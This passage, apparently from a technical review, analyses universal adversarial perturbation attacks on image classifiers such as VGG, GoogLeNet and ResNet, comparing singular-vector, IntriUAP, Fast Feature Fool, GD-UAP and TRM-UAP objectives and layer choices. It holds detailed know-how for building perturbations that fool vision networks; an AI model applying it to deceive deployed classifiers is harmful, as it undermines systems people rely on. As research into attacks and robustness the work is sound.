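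Singular vectors offer a way to maximise the difference. The top right singular vector v of a matrix W is the input of length 1 for which the output Wv is longest, and the length of that output is the top singular value. Take the matrix

W = [0 3; 1 0]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. It turns an input (a, b) into (3b, a). The input (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), which is no longer than before, while (0, 1) becomes (3, 0). Every other input of length 1 gives an output with a length between 1 and 3. The top right singular vector is therefore (0, 1), and the top singular value is 3. The vector −v works equally well.

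### The singular-vector attack

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, treat all the layers up to a chosen layer k as one matrix. For a small δ, the change in that layer's output is approximately linear:

aₖ(x + δ) − aₖ(x) ≈ Jₖ(x)δ

The Jacobian Jₖ(x) contains the rate at which each activation changes with each pixel value. It depends on the image, because the image determines which ReLUs are active. The attack uses 64 photographs and looks for the δ that maximises

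Σₓ ‖Jₖ(x)δ‖_q^q, with ‖δ‖∞ = 10

The q-norm of a vector, (|a₁|^q + … + |a_N|^q)^(1/q), extends the choice beyond the mean and the L2 norm. With q = 1 it is N times the mean absolute value, and with q = 2 it is the L2 norm. Exponents above 2 give even more weight to concentrated changes relative to spread-out ones. At q = 5, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has a norm of only 1.32, while (4, 0, 0, 0) has a norm of 4.

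The attack finds δ with a version of the power method, which repeats four operations:

1. Multiply δ by the Jacobians of all 64 images.
2. Raise the size of each resulting number to the power q − 1 and keep its sign.
3. Multiply by the transposed Jacobians, which brings the result back to the pixels.
4. Keep only the signs and multiply them by 10.

The last operation sets almost every value of δ to +10 or −10. Storing the full matrix for one early layer of VGG-19 would take about 30 terabytes, so the program computes only the products.

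With q = 10, the results were:

| Network and layer | Singular value | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, second pooling layer | 1,166 | 52% |
| VGG-16, first convolution of block 3 | 2,200 | 39% |
| VGG-16, third convolution of block 3 | 6,283 | 50% |
| VGG-19, second pooling layer | 785 | 60% |
| ResNet-50, first convolution | 60 | 44% |
| ResNet-50, a layer in the last stage | 139 | 34% |

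A layer that δ can disturb more strongly is not necessarily a better one to attack. In ResNet-50, the late layer's singular value is more than twice that of the first convolution, but its fooling rate is ten points lower. The singular value is useful for improving δ at a given layer, but not for choosing between layers.

Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that singular values could measure the robustness of whole networks. ResNet-50 fits this suggestion, with lower singular values and a lower best fooling rate than the VGG networks. The comparison between VGG-16 and VGG-19 fits less well, because VGG-19 has the lower singular value in all four layers listed for both networks but a best fooling rate eight points higher.

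The evidence on q conflicts too. On VGG-19, the fooling rate rose with q up to about 5, which favours concentrated changes. Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, found almost the opposite on most of the networks they tested. They also developed a sparse version that changes only 5% of the pixels, but by much more than 10. Of the six exponents they tried, from 1 to 10, q = 1 gave the best sparse attack on all nine networks in their main comparison, including two vision transformers. Whether a measure should favour concentrated responses seems to depend on the network and the attack, so GD-UAP's gain from the L2 norm on three networks may not carry over to others.

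### IntriUAP

IntriUAP uses the singular vectors of each layer's weights instead of photographs. These vectors are the same for every image, so the attack computes them once. It treats convolutions and fully connected layers as linear. It also treats batch normalisation as linear, because in a trained network it multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds a constant.

Let dₖ be the disturbance that reaches linear layer k, and vₖ that layer's top right singular vector. The objective is

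J(δ) = |d₁ · v₁| + … + |dₙ · vₙ|, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10

Each dot product equals the length of dₖ times the cosine of the angle between dₖ and vₖ, so it grows as the disturbance gets larger or lines up better with vₖ. We take the absolute value because vₖ and −vₖ are equally good directions.

The attack starts from an artificial background, such as noise in the range of image values, and tracks the disturbance from layer to layer. It then takes a gradient step on the perturbation δ, clips the result and repeats until the objective stops improving. Unlike GD-UAP, it doesn't use photographs to decide when to stop.

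### The assumption about non-linear layers

Yan and Tian justify ignoring the non-linear layers by assuming that these never amplify a disturbance. The formal condition is a Lipschitz constant of 1. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review this concept, which limits how far apart a function can move two inputs:

‖f(u) − f(v)‖₂ ≤ K‖u − v‖₂ for all u and v

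A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest K for which any two outputs are at most K times as far apart as their inputs. The ReLU has a constant of 1. For example, inputs of 3 and 1 stay 2 apart, while inputs of 3 and −5 go from 8 apart to 3 apart. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives an upper bound for the whole network. If every activation function has a constant of at most 1, the network can therefore amplify a disturbance by at most the product of its linear layers' largest singular values.

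This is only an upper limit, and a network can stay well below it. Two consecutive layers that both use the 2-by-2 matrix above have a limit of 3 × 3 = 9. But the first layer turns the input it amplifies most, (0, 1), into (3, 0), which is in the direction the second layer amplifies least. Together they turn (a, b) into (3a, 3b), so they amplify every input by exactly 3. IntriUAP has to find a compromise between the directions that suit different layers. A ReLU can also block a disturbance completely, which the assumption allows.

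Some of the tested networks don't strictly meet the condition. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) shows that max-pooling has a Lipschitz constant above 1 when its windows overlap, because one input can appear in several outputs. The constant is 2 for 3-by-3 windows that move two pixels at a time. AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 have such windows, while the VGG networks use non-overlapping 2-by-2 ones. This may matter little in practice, since IntriUAP works best on AlexNet.

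Multiplying the singular values of the linear layers in a residual block gives the wrong limit on how much the block can amplify, because the block adds its input to the output of those layers. Luo and colleagues show that when two functions are added, their limits add too. If the layers inside a block amplify by at most 0.5, the whole block can amplify by up to 1.5, since the unchanged input contributes 1.

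The effect of the background also suggests that the non-linear layers matter. Switching from noise in the image range to uniform noise lowered the fooling rate from 93.4% to 80.4% on VGG-16 and from 65.5% to 48.0% on ResNet-152. In a purely linear network, the background would cancel out when the attack computes the disturbance. It probably matters here because it determines which ReLUs let the disturbance through.

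### IntriUAP's results

The attack's best fooling rates were 94.0% on AlexNet, 93.4% on VGG-16, 92.3% on VGG-19, 65.5% on ResNet-152 and 60.4% on GoogLeNet. It is much stronger on plain chains of layers, which fit its theory best, than on networks with branches or shortcuts. It does worst on GoogLeNet, where Cosine-UAP scored 27 points higher. TRM-UAP, which Yan and Tian leave out of their comparison, scores higher on three of the five networks.

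AlexNet was the best surrogate in black-box tests. Perturbations computed on it changed an average of 59% of the labels on the other four networks, compared with 41% for perturbations computed on GoogLeNet.

IntriUAP performs far better than the earlier singular-vector attack, which reached 52% on VGG-16 and 60% on VGG-19. When Kuvshinova and colleagues reran the earlier attack on ResNet-152 with 256 images, searching for the best layer and exponent, it reached only 35.9%. But that attack targets a single layer and relies on a linear approximation, while IntriUAP combines many layers and updates δ by gradient steps. The gap therefore can't be attributed to the use of weight matrices alone.

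The reported loss of only 4% when the attacker knows half of the linear layers also needs qualification. Yan and Tian state it as a general result in their abstract, but their detailed figures show it for only two of four networks:

| Network | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known | All known | Loss at 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.4% | 90.0% | 92.8% | 94.0% | 4.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 40.7% | 56.2% | 59.8% | 60.4% | 4.2 |
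| VGG-19 | 73.5% | 78.6% | 91.3% | 92.3% | 13.7 |
| VGG-16 | 58.0% | 67.1% | 91.5% | 93.4% | 26.3 |

The average loss at 50% is about 12 points. On the VGG networks, the attacker needs about three quarters of the network to come close to the full result.

Yan and Tian also leave unclear what the percentages refer to, describing them both as shares of the linear layers and as shares of the network's parameters. These are very different in VGG-16, because the first fully connected layer holds about three quarters of the weights. Half of the layers would include only convolutions, whereas half of the parameters would include every convolution and part of that fully connected layer.

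## Combining layers by sum or by product

The attack must combine the responses of the chosen layers into a single number to maximise. Liu and colleagues first write the problem as a separate maximisation for each layer. However, the perturbation that is best for one layer is rarely best for the others, so the attack needs a rule for trading off their responses.

Let rᵢ be the response of layer i, under whichever measure is used, and let K be the number of layers. The two simplest ways to combine the responses are to add them or multiply them.

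### The two published losses

Mopuri and Garg multiply. Fast Feature Fool minimises

Loss = −log(m₁(δ) × m₂(δ) × … × m_K(δ)), with ‖δ‖∞ < 10

where mᵢ(δ) is the mean activation of layer i, after the ReLU, when the network receives δ alone. The minus sign is there because optimisation software normally minimises, so a lower loss means a larger product. GD-UAP has the same loss with L2 norms in place of the means:

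Loss = −log(‖a₁(δ)‖₂ × ‖a₂(δ)‖₂ × … × ‖a_K(δ)‖₂)

When GD-UAP uses noise images or photographs, Mopuri and colleagues compute this logarithm for each input x + δ and add up the results.

The logarithm of a product equals the sum of the logarithms:

log(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_K) = log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log r_K

Lee and colleagues write GD-UAP's loss in this second form, averaged over noise inputs. Both rules therefore add one term per layer, but the sum rule adds the raw responses and the product rule adds their logarithms. Maximising the raw sum also maximises the arithmetic mean of the responses, while maximising the log-product maximises their geometric mean.

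### How much each layer counts

The papers do not write out the gradients of the two rules, but they follow directly from the chain rule:

∇(r₁ + … + r_K) = ∇r₁ + … + ∇r_K

∇(log r₁ + … + log r_K) = ∇r₁/r₁ + … + ∇r_K/r_K

The raw sum gives every layer's gradient a weight of 1. The log-product gives it a weight of 1 divided by the layer's current response, so a layer with a response of 0.1 has a weight of 10, and a layer with a response of 10 has a weight of 0.1. These weights change during the attack, halving when a layer's response doubles.

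Suppose two layers respond at 10 and 0.1, and the attacker can either raise the first by 1 or raise the second by 0.1:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum | Product | Log of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Raise layer 1 by 1 | 11 | 0.1 | 11.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Raise layer 2 by 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 10.2 | 2 | 0.69 |

Raising layer 1 increases the sum more, by 1 compared with 0.1. Raising layer 2 increases the product more, because it doubles the product, while raising layer 1 adds only 10%. The change in the sum depends on the absolute gain in response, while the change in the product depends on the percentage gain in each layer. A real gradient step does not raise one layer alone, because any change to δ affects both.

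### Layers on different scales

Multiplying all of a layer's responses by a fixed positive number c adds a constant to the log-product:

log(c · rᵢ) = log c + log rᵢ

The constant does not depend on δ, so it does not affect the gradient. In the example, measuring layer 2 in units a hundred times smaller would turn its 0.1 into 10. Doubling its response would still add 0.69 to the log-product, but it would add 10 to the raw sum instead of 0.1, so layer 2 would matter as much as layer 1 in the sum.

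Layers differ in scale partly because they differ in size. The first convolution layer of VGG-16 has about 3.2 million units, 32 times as many as the last, which has about 100,000. If a typical activation were equally large in both, the L2 norm of the first layer would be √32, or about 5.7, times that of the last. A raw sum of norms would then give the first layer more weight just because it has more units. In the log-product used by Fast Feature Fool and GD-UAP, layer size only adds a constant to the loss, so it drops out of the gradient. An L2 norm therefore gives the same gradient as a root-mean-square activation, and a mean gives the same gradient as a total.

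A stronger argument for the logarithm, which the papers do not make, is that the scale of a hidden layer in a ReLU network is partly arbitrary, because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z) for any positive c. In a plain chain such as VGG-16, multiplying all the weights and biases of one convolution layer by 100 and dividing the weights of the next layer by 100 would leave every class score unchanged. The log-product would have the same gradient for both versions of the network, but the raw sum would not, so an attack using the sum could find different perturbations for two networks that classify every image identically.

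An adaptive optimiser cannot correct the imbalance between layers in the raw sum. It rescales the gradient at each pixel only after the backward pass has added the layers' contributions together, when a layer with large values has already outweighed the rest.

The log-product does not treat all depths alike, though. Define the gain of layer i as its response divided by that of the layer before it, gᵢ = rᵢ/rᵢ₋₁, and let r₀ be the size of δ. With three layers, the responses are r₀g₁, r₀g₁g₂ and r₀g₁g₂g₃, so

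log(r₁r₂r₃) = 3 log r₀ + 3 log g₁ + 2 log g₂ + log g₃

The first gain counts three times and the last only once. For the 13 convolution layers of VGG-16, the first gain would count 13 times. An attack on the last layer alone would count every gain once. Including all layers in a log-product therefore emphasises early amplification, although the attack cannot adjust the gains independently.

### Why the losses include a logarithm

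For a single input, the product P and its logarithm have gradients in the same direction:

∇P = P · (∇r₁/r₁ + … + ∇r_K/r_K) = P · ∇(log P)

P is positive, so it changes only the length of the gradient. An attacker who could take infinitely small steps with perfect arithmetic would follow the same path with either objective.

Mopuri and Garg take the logarithm to avoid extreme values near zero, which are easy to reach. If each of VGG-19's 16 convolution layers had a mean activation of 0.001, the product would be 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer would store zero. The sum of the logarithms is about −110.5, which the format can store easily. The program must take each layer's logarithm before combining them, as in Lee and colleagues' form of the loss, because a product computed first would already have become zero.

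The product can also become too large. Thirteen layers, each with an L2 norm of 1,000, give a product of 10³⁹, which exceeds the 32-bit floating-point maximum of about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Liu and colleagues raise the problem of large values, writing that the logarithm prevents gradient explosions.

Step size is another reason. With a fixed η, the length of each step on the raw product is proportional to P. If P rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶ during a run, that factor grows a trillionfold. A step size large enough to make progress at the start would later push most pixels straight to the limit of ±10.

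Fast Feature Fool and GD-UAP both use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.1. Adam divides a running average of each pixel's gradient by the typical size of recent gradients there, so a constant factor in the gradient almost cancels out. But P changes during the optimisation, and while it grows quickly, the latest gradients outweigh the earlier ones in Adam's averages. When P is tiny, the gradient can fall below the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator, normally 10⁻⁸, and the steps shrink almost to zero.

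*Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) shows how much the handling of gradients can matter, although it used an output loss. The attacked network classified 95.2% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. A universal perturbation computed with plain stochastic gradient steps cut the accuracy to 42.6%. Adam cut it to 13.3% and projected gradient descent to 13.8%, and both were less sensitive to the learning rate. Both normalise the gradient in some way, but gradient steps with momentum, which average past gradients without normalising them, cut the accuracy to 13.1%, so the size of the gradient cannot be the whole explanation.

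The product and its logarithm are no longer equivalent when the attack uses several inputs. Suppose the product of the responses is 100 for one noise image and 1 for another. If the attacker adds the two products, the first image's gradient gets 100 times the weight of the second image's. If the attacker adds their logarithms, as GD-UAP does, the weights are equal. With noise images or photographs, the logarithm therefore changes the direction of the step as well as its length.

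### A layer with no response

If every unit in a layer is inactive, the layer's response and its gradient are both zero. The product of the layers' responses is then zero too. The product's gradient is also zero, because every term in it contains either the inactive layer's response or that response's gradient, so a single inactive layer would stop the attack.

Taking the logarithm makes this worse in one respect. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and the layer's contribution to the gradient becomes 0/0. Software normally returns "not a number" for this, which can spread to every pixel of δ in a single step. The usual remedy is to add a small positive constant ε:

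log(rᵢ + ε), with gradient ∇rᵢ/(rᵢ + ε)

A silent layer now contributes nothing and the others carry on as before. The constant does not wake the silent layer.

The formulas printed for Fast Feature Fool, GD-UAP and PSP-UAP have no such constant. TRM-UAP has one, with a suggested value of 10⁻⁹, but uses it to replace the responses of the layers it leaves out, which adds a fixed number to the objective without changing the gradient. A layer with no active units is unlikely in these networks anyway, since even the smaller convolution layers have tens of thousands of units, many with biases that can activate them without any input.

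The constant ε should be much smaller than any response that matters. With ε = 1 in the earlier example, the weights of the two layers would be 0.09 and 0.91, so the weaker layer would have 10 times the stronger layer's weight instead of 100 times. With ε = 1,000, the weights would be almost equal. A very large ε therefore turns the log-product back into a raw sum, apart from an overall factor.

### Whether every layer has to rise

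Mopuri and Garg say the product is a stronger constraint than the sum because it "forces activations at all layers to increase" if the loss is to fall. Taken literally, this is wrong. If one layer's response rises from 10 to 30 while another's falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the product rises from 1 to 1.5 and the loss falls.

Maximising the product discourages the attack from neglecting any layer. If one layer's response falls by half, the product of the others must at least double to compensate, and if it falls to a hundredth, that product must grow a hundredfold. Under the sum, the attack could lose the second layer's response entirely and compensate by raising the first layer's from 10 to 10.1.

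The same holds for individual steps. To a first approximation, a small step along the gradient of the log-product raises layer j only if

∇rⱼ · (∇r₁/r₁ + … + ∇r_K/r_K) > 0

so a layer whose gradient points against the combined gradient will lose some of its response. To require a rise everywhere, the attacker would have to maximise the smallest proportional gain among the layers, and neither Fast Feature Fool nor GD-UAP does this.

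In practice, the responses of many layers may well rise together, since each layer feeds the next. Neither paper tracks every layer's response during optimisation, which would show how often the literal claim holds.

### The evidence that the product works better

In Fast Feature Fool, Mopuri and Garg report that the product gave a stronger perturbation than other ways of combining the layers, such as the sum. Mopuri and colleagues make the same claim for GD-UAP. Neither paper includes results for this comparison. The tables in Fast Feature Fool cover transfer between networks and datasets, a different starting perturbation, and computing time. The only direct comparison of objectives in the GD-UAP tables is between the mean and the L2 norm.

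The observation is hard to assess because the papers do not report the size of the difference, the networks on which it appeared, or whether the responses were put on a common scale before being added. They also do not mention a separate learning rate for the sum. A raw sum of L2 norms could have performed worse simply because one or two layers dominated it.

The later experiments do not settle the matter, because none of them replaces a sum with a product while keeping everything else the same. Liu and colleagues vary the negative term and the depth of the layers. Lee and colleagues vary the artificial inputs, image transformations and sample weighting. Yan and Tian vary the background and the share of the network that the attacker knows.

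Comparing fooling rates across papers is no substitute, because the same log-product objective can give very different results in different hands. For their own comparison, Liu and colleagues reran GD-UAP with a setup matched to that of TRM-UAP:

| Network | GD-UAP, original figure with noise images | GD-UAP, rerun by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 63.1% | 90.0% |
| VGG-19 | 64.7% | 87.3% |
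| ResNet-152 | 37.3% | 46.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 71.4% | 45.9% |

The rate rose by 27 points on VGG-16 and fell by 26 on GoogLeNet. Setup differences with effects this large could easily hide an effect of the combination rule or be mistaken for one.

A proper test would keep the network, layers, measure, inputs and starting perturbations fixed, choose the step size separately for each rule, and repeat every run several times. It should also include a third rule, which divides each response by its value at the start of the attack and adds up the results:

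r₁(δ)/r₁(δ₀) + … + r_K(δ)/r_K(δ₀)

where δ₀ is the starting perturbation. At the first step this normalised sum has exactly the same gradient as the log-product. Later they diverge, because its weights stay fixed while those of the log-product fall for layers that have already grown. If the normalised sum did as well as the log-product, the advantage would come from removing differences in scale. If it did clearly worse, the shifting weights would matter too.

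Until someone runs such a test, the case for the log-product is mainly mathematical. Its insensitivity to scale is an advantage because it removes the need to choose a weight for each layer by hand. But it is not clear that a balanced increase across layers changes more labels than a large increase in a few.

### Weighted logarithms in TRM-UAP

TRM-UAP keeps the logarithms but has two sums of them, one for the positive pre-activations and one for the negative:

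J(δ) = Σ log ‖z₊‖₂ − α · Σ log ‖z₋‖₂

The first sum runs over the first l′ convolution layers and the second over the first l″, where l′ and l″ can differ. The objective is thus the logarithm of one product divided by another product raised to the power α. GD-UAP's objective is the special case in which the first sum covers every convolution layer and the second covers none.

The gradient follows the same pattern as before, weighting each positive response by 1/‖z₊‖₂ and each negative one by −α/‖z₋‖₂. The second weight grows in magnitude as the attack shrinks the negative response. If a layer's negative response reached zero, the objective would become infinite, so it would be sensible to add a small constant inside the second logarithm as well.

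The parameter α sets how much a percentage change in a layer's negative response counts relative to one in its positive response. With α = 1.5, the value for ResNet-152, reducing the negative response by 1% improves the objective about as much as raising the positive response by 1.5%. Liu and colleagues give two reasons for introducing α. The first is that the two responses have different scales, but a fixed difference in scale cannot justify α, since multiplying either response by a constant only adds a constant to J. The second, that the two responses behave differently from layer to layer, does support including it.

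### The raw sum in IntriUAP

IntriUAP adds the absolute dot products |dₖ · vₖ| without taking logarithms, where dₖ is the disturbance entering layer k and vₖ is that layer's top singular vector. Yan and Tian's limit on the network's total amplification contains a product of gains, whereas Fast Feature Fool uses a product of responses. Neither product leads directly to a sum of dot products.

The objective does not divide by the length of the disturbance, so a large disturbance can count for more than a well-aligned one. For example, a perfectly aligned disturbance of length 1 at an early layer adds 1 to the sum, while a disturbance of length 50 with a cosine of 0.1 at a later layer adds 5. If disturbances grow with depth, the later layers could dominate the sum. Yan and Tian do not report the size of the individual terms, so it is unclear how much this happens in the networks they attack.

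The sum also leaves out how strongly each layer amplifies. If σₖ is the top singular value of layer k, the disturbance leaving that layer has a length of at least σₖ|dₖ · vₖ|. For the same dot product, this lower bound is ten times larger when σₖ is 20 than when it is 2, but both layers count equally in the objective. If the objective summed logarithms instead, leaving out σₖ would not matter, because log σₖ is a constant and does not change which input maximises the sum.

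Logarithms would cause a different problem, however, because a dot product can be positive, negative or zero, whereas a response such as an L2 norm is normally well above zero. Two random directions in a space of 100,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in absolute value, so many terms could start close to zero. The log-product would give the largest weights to the layers whose dot products were closest to zero, and those weights would change sharply from step to step. The raw sum does not favour those layers, so it is a reasonable choice here.

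A raw sum is also reasonable when the terms are already on a common scale, as with cosines, which cannot exceed 1, or responses divided by their starting values. An attacker may also want the largest layers to dominate, for instance after finding that disturbances there change the most labels, but giving those layers explicit weights would be clearer. With a single layer and a single input, the choice between sum and product hardly matters, because the response and its logarithm have the same gradient direction and reach their maximum at the same point.

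The position of the logarithm matters as much as the choice of rule. At a concat layer, the norm combines the parallel branches before the logarithm is applied, so the branches do not get separate weights as separate layers would. A multiplier inside the logarithm, like the sample weights in Lee and colleagues' printed loss, adds only a constant if the optimiser treats it as fixed. To change how much a term counts, the multiplier must be outside the logarithm, as α is in TRM-UAP.

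## Choosing layers in plain, inception and residual networks

The attacker has to choose the K layers whose responses an activation objective combines. This is mostly a choice of depth in a plain chain of layers, but in a network with branches or shortcuts the attacker also has to decide what counts as a layer.

### Plain networks

CaffeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 are plain chains of layers. Mopuri and Garg use all the convolution layers in each, so K is 5, 13 and 16 respectively. They leave out the fully connected layers because these only classify the features that the convolution layers extract. They also found the convolution layers sufficient in practice. For GD-UAP, Mopuri and colleagues go further and claim that the attack works better with the convolution layers alone than with every layer.

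Neither claim comes with fooling rates. The stated reason is also incomplete, because a strong false response in a fully connected layer should disturb the classification at least as directly as one in a convolution layer. Adding VGG-16's three fully connected layers would increase the number of terms in the objective from 13 to 16 and shift some of the optimisation away from the layers where the disturbance builds up. That may be why adding them did not help, but this is a guess.

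### An inception block, branch by branch

GoogLeNet begins with three ordinary convolutions, and nine inception blocks follow. In the layout that Szegedy and colleagues give, the first block receives 192 channels on a 28-by-28 grid and passes them through four parallel branches:

| Branch | Steps | Output channels |
|---|---|---|
| 1-by-1 | 1-by-1 convolution | 64 |
| 3-by-3 | 1-by-1 convolution to 96 channels, then 3-by-3 convolution | 128 |
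| 5-by-5 | 1-by-1 convolution to 16 channels, then 5-by-5 convolution | 32 |
| Pooling | max-pooling, then 1-by-1 convolution | 32 |

Every branch keeps the 28-by-28 grid, so the concat layer can stack the four outputs into 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 channels. This layer has no weights and leaves the values unchanged.

A 1-by-1 convolution takes a weighted sum over the channels at a single position. The two that come before larger filters are reduction convolutions, which save computation by cutting the number of channels. Applied directly to 192 channels, the 5-by-5 convolution would need 25 × 192 × 32 = 153,600 weights. With the reduction, the whole branch needs 192 × 16 + 25 × 16 × 32 = 15,872, about a tenth as many. A ReLU follows every convolution, including the reductions, so each block has six layers that the objective could include.

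### The concat rule

For GoogLeNet, Mopuri and Garg use the three convolutions outside the inception blocks and the concat layer of each of the nine blocks. This gives 3 + 9 = 12 terms. Using every convolution would give 3 + 9 × 6 = 57, because each block contains six. Both counts agree with the published layout. GoogLeNet is usually described as 22 layers deep, which includes the three early convolutions, two layers for each block and the fully connected layer. Each block counts as two layers because no branch has more than two convolutions in a row.

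The concat rule also raises the three early convolutions' share of the terms to 25%, from 5% when every convolution counts. Since each term in a log-product responds to percentage changes, this gives the start of the network much more influence.

In an inception block, the activations of the 1-by-1, 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 convolutions and of the convolution after the pooling are the channels of the concat layer. Mopuri and Garg argue that maximising the concat layer "inherently takes care of" the convolutions inside the block, because they are part of it. This is true of those four, but the other two, the reduction convolutions, affect the concat layer only through the larger filters that follow them. Of GoogLeNet's 57 convolutions, 18 are reduction convolutions.

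The gradient passes through the reductions, but it doesn't always increase their activations. Suppose a unit in the 3-by-3 convolution receives reduction activations of 3 and 1, with weights of 2 and −1, giving it an activation of 6 − 1 = 5. To raise this, the attack should increase the 3 and decrease the 1, whereas a separate term for the reduction layer would increase both. Under the concat rule, the reduction activations therefore move in whichever direction most increases the block's output. That may well be an advantage, since only the block's output reaches the rest of the network, but it is not the same as maximising all six layers.

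### Adding within a block, multiplying across blocks

With m₁ to m₄ as the mean activations of the four branches in the order of the table, the mean of the first concat layer is

m = (64m₁ + 128m₂ + 32m₃ + 32m₄) / 256 = 0.25m₁ + 0.5m₂ + 0.125m₃ + 0.125m₄

The objective thus adds the branches within each block, weighted by their channels, and multiplies the results across blocks. Mopuri and Garg prefer a product to a sum because it discourages the attack from neglecting a layer, but their rule still uses a sum within each block.

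Suppose all four branches start with a mean of 1. The concat rule and a product with a separate factor for each branch then respond very differently to the same changes:

| Change | Block mean | Log of block mean | Sum of the four branch logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3-by-3 branch doubles | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 5-by-5 branch doubles | 1.125 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 5-by-5 and pooling branches fall silent | 0.75 | −0.29 | minus infinity |

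When two branches are inactive, the block's mean falls by 25%, and the attack could make up for that by raising the other two by a third. If each branch had its own factor, the same two inactive branches would make the whole product zero.

GD-UAP's L2 norm penalises silent branches even less. The norm of the concat layer is the square root of the sum of the squared branch norms. If every channel responds equally strongly, losing the two 32-channel branches in GoogLeNet's first inception block lowers the norm by only 13%. This block is fairly typical, since the 5-by-5 and pooling branches hold between 22% and 33% of the channels in the other eight.

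It is hard to predict whether neglecting a branch weakens the attack. The filters in the next block combine all 256 channels, so a strong disturbance in 192 of them still reaches every filter. But the 64 undisturbed channels also pass on information about the original image.

### Residual and dense blocks

A residual block adds its input x to the output F(x) of its own convolutions and then applies a ReLU:

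y = max(0, x + F(x))

ResNet-152 has one initial convolution followed by 50 residual blocks, each with three convolutions in its main path. Using the initial convolution and the block outputs gives 51 terms, compared with 151 for using every convolution except the few on the shortcuts.

GD-UAP uses the last layer of each residual block. It measures activations after the non-linearity, and the block's last ReLU comes after the addition, so it presumably measures the block's output y and not the convolutions' output F(x). The measured response then includes the input x carried by the skip connection. If x has a mean of 10 and the convolutions add 1, the output has a mean of 11, and setting the convolutions' output to zero would reduce that mean by only 9%.

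The part carried forward also counts again in later blocks. If three successive blocks each add 1 to a response that starts at 10, their outputs are 11, 12 and 13, and the product is 1,716. Raising the initial response by 1 raises all three outputs and increases the product by 27%. Raising the last block's contribution by 1 raises only the last output and increases the product by 8%. The longest run of same-sized blocks in ResNet-152 is 36, so an early gain could appear in dozens of terms. In practice it appears only in part, because later convolutions can subtract from it and the ReLU removes whatever falls below zero.

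An attacker measuring each block's own contribution could use F(x) before the addition. TRM-UAP's formula, which splits each convolution's output into positive and negative values, does this if applied literally to a block's last convolution. But a negative value there doesn't mean that the unit is inactive. If x is 5 and F(x) is −2, the unit is active, with a value of 3, yet the negative term pushes the −2 upwards as if the unit were inactive. This still raises the block's output, so it may do no harm.

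DenseNet is built from dense blocks, which stack channels instead of summing them. Each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in the block and appends its own channels to the stack. The first dense block of DenseNet-121 starts with 64 channels and appends 32 in each of six layers, for a total of 256. An objective that measured the stack after every layer would count the first layer's channels six times and the last layer's once. The stack passes these channels on unchanged, unlike a residual sum. Using one term for the end of each dense block and one for each convolution outside the blocks would reduce the objective from a possible 120 terms to 8. GD-UAP's classification experiments did not include DenseNet, so its evidence for using block outputs does not extend to that network.

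### Block outputs compared with all inner layers

That evidence is a single observation by Mopuri and colleagues, who report that, in networks such as GoogLeNet and ResNet, optimising the block outputs and the independent convolutions fools the network about as well as optimising all the intermediate layers, including those inside the blocks. They chose the block outputs for efficiency, but give no fooling rates or computing times for the comparison.

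If they are right, treating branches unequally makes little difference, since the version with every inner layer gives each branch its own term. The shorter list probably saves little computation too, because both versions have to run every convolution forwards and backwards for the gradient to reach the pixels. On GoogLeNet, it saves only the calculation of 45 norms and their gradients.

Liu and colleagues later reran GD-UAP, which they describe as attacking the activations of all convolution layers together. If their rerun followed that description, it used 57 terms on GoogLeNet, compared with 12 in the original, which could help explain its much lower fooling rate there. However, the rerun beat the original on ResNet-152, where the choice of layers would have differed in the same way.

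### Truncation in TRM-UAP

Fast Feature Fool and GD-UAP cover the full depth of the convolutional part. TRM-UAP leaves out its deep end. If a network has L convolution layers and the attack keeps the first l, the truncation rate is

TR = (L − l) / L

Liu and colleagues base this on the idea that shallow layers detect generic patterns, which differ little between networks, while deep layers detect patterns specific to one network and its training data. Disturbing the shallow layers should therefore transfer better. They also set separate truncation rates for the positive and negative terms of their objective:

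| Network | Positive rate | Negative rate | Layers kept, positive | Layers kept, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0 | 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | 0.2 | 0.3 | about 10 of 13 | about 9 of 13 |
| VGG-19 | 0.2 | 0.2 | about 13 of 16 | about 13 of 16 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.4 | 0.3 | about 34 of 57 | about 40 of 57 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.7 | 0.8 | about 45 of 151 | about 30 of 151 |

The last two columns follow from the rates if every convolution counts as a layer. The rates show no simple pattern. On AlexNet, the positive term covers the whole network and the negative term covers only the first layer, whereas the negative term reaches deeper than the positive one on GoogLeNet.

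Liu and colleagues justified the separate rates by measuring the positive response at each convolution layer of VGG-19. They found that different rates for the two terms gave a larger total response than equal rates or no truncation, and expected this to raise the fooling rate. Yet their final setting for VGG-19 uses 0.2 for both terms, so a larger total response evidently did not decide the choice.

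The definition is also ambiguous for networks with parallel branches. Liu and colleagues number the convolution layers from shallow to deep and do not mention concat layers, which suggests that all 57 convolutions of GoogLeNet count. A positive rate of 0.4 would then keep the three early convolutions, five complete inception blocks and one convolution of the sixth, which would depend on the order the program lists the branches in. Under the concat rule, the same rate would keep seven of 12 terms, ending after the fourth block. Anyone reproducing the attack therefore needs the list of layers as well as the rate.

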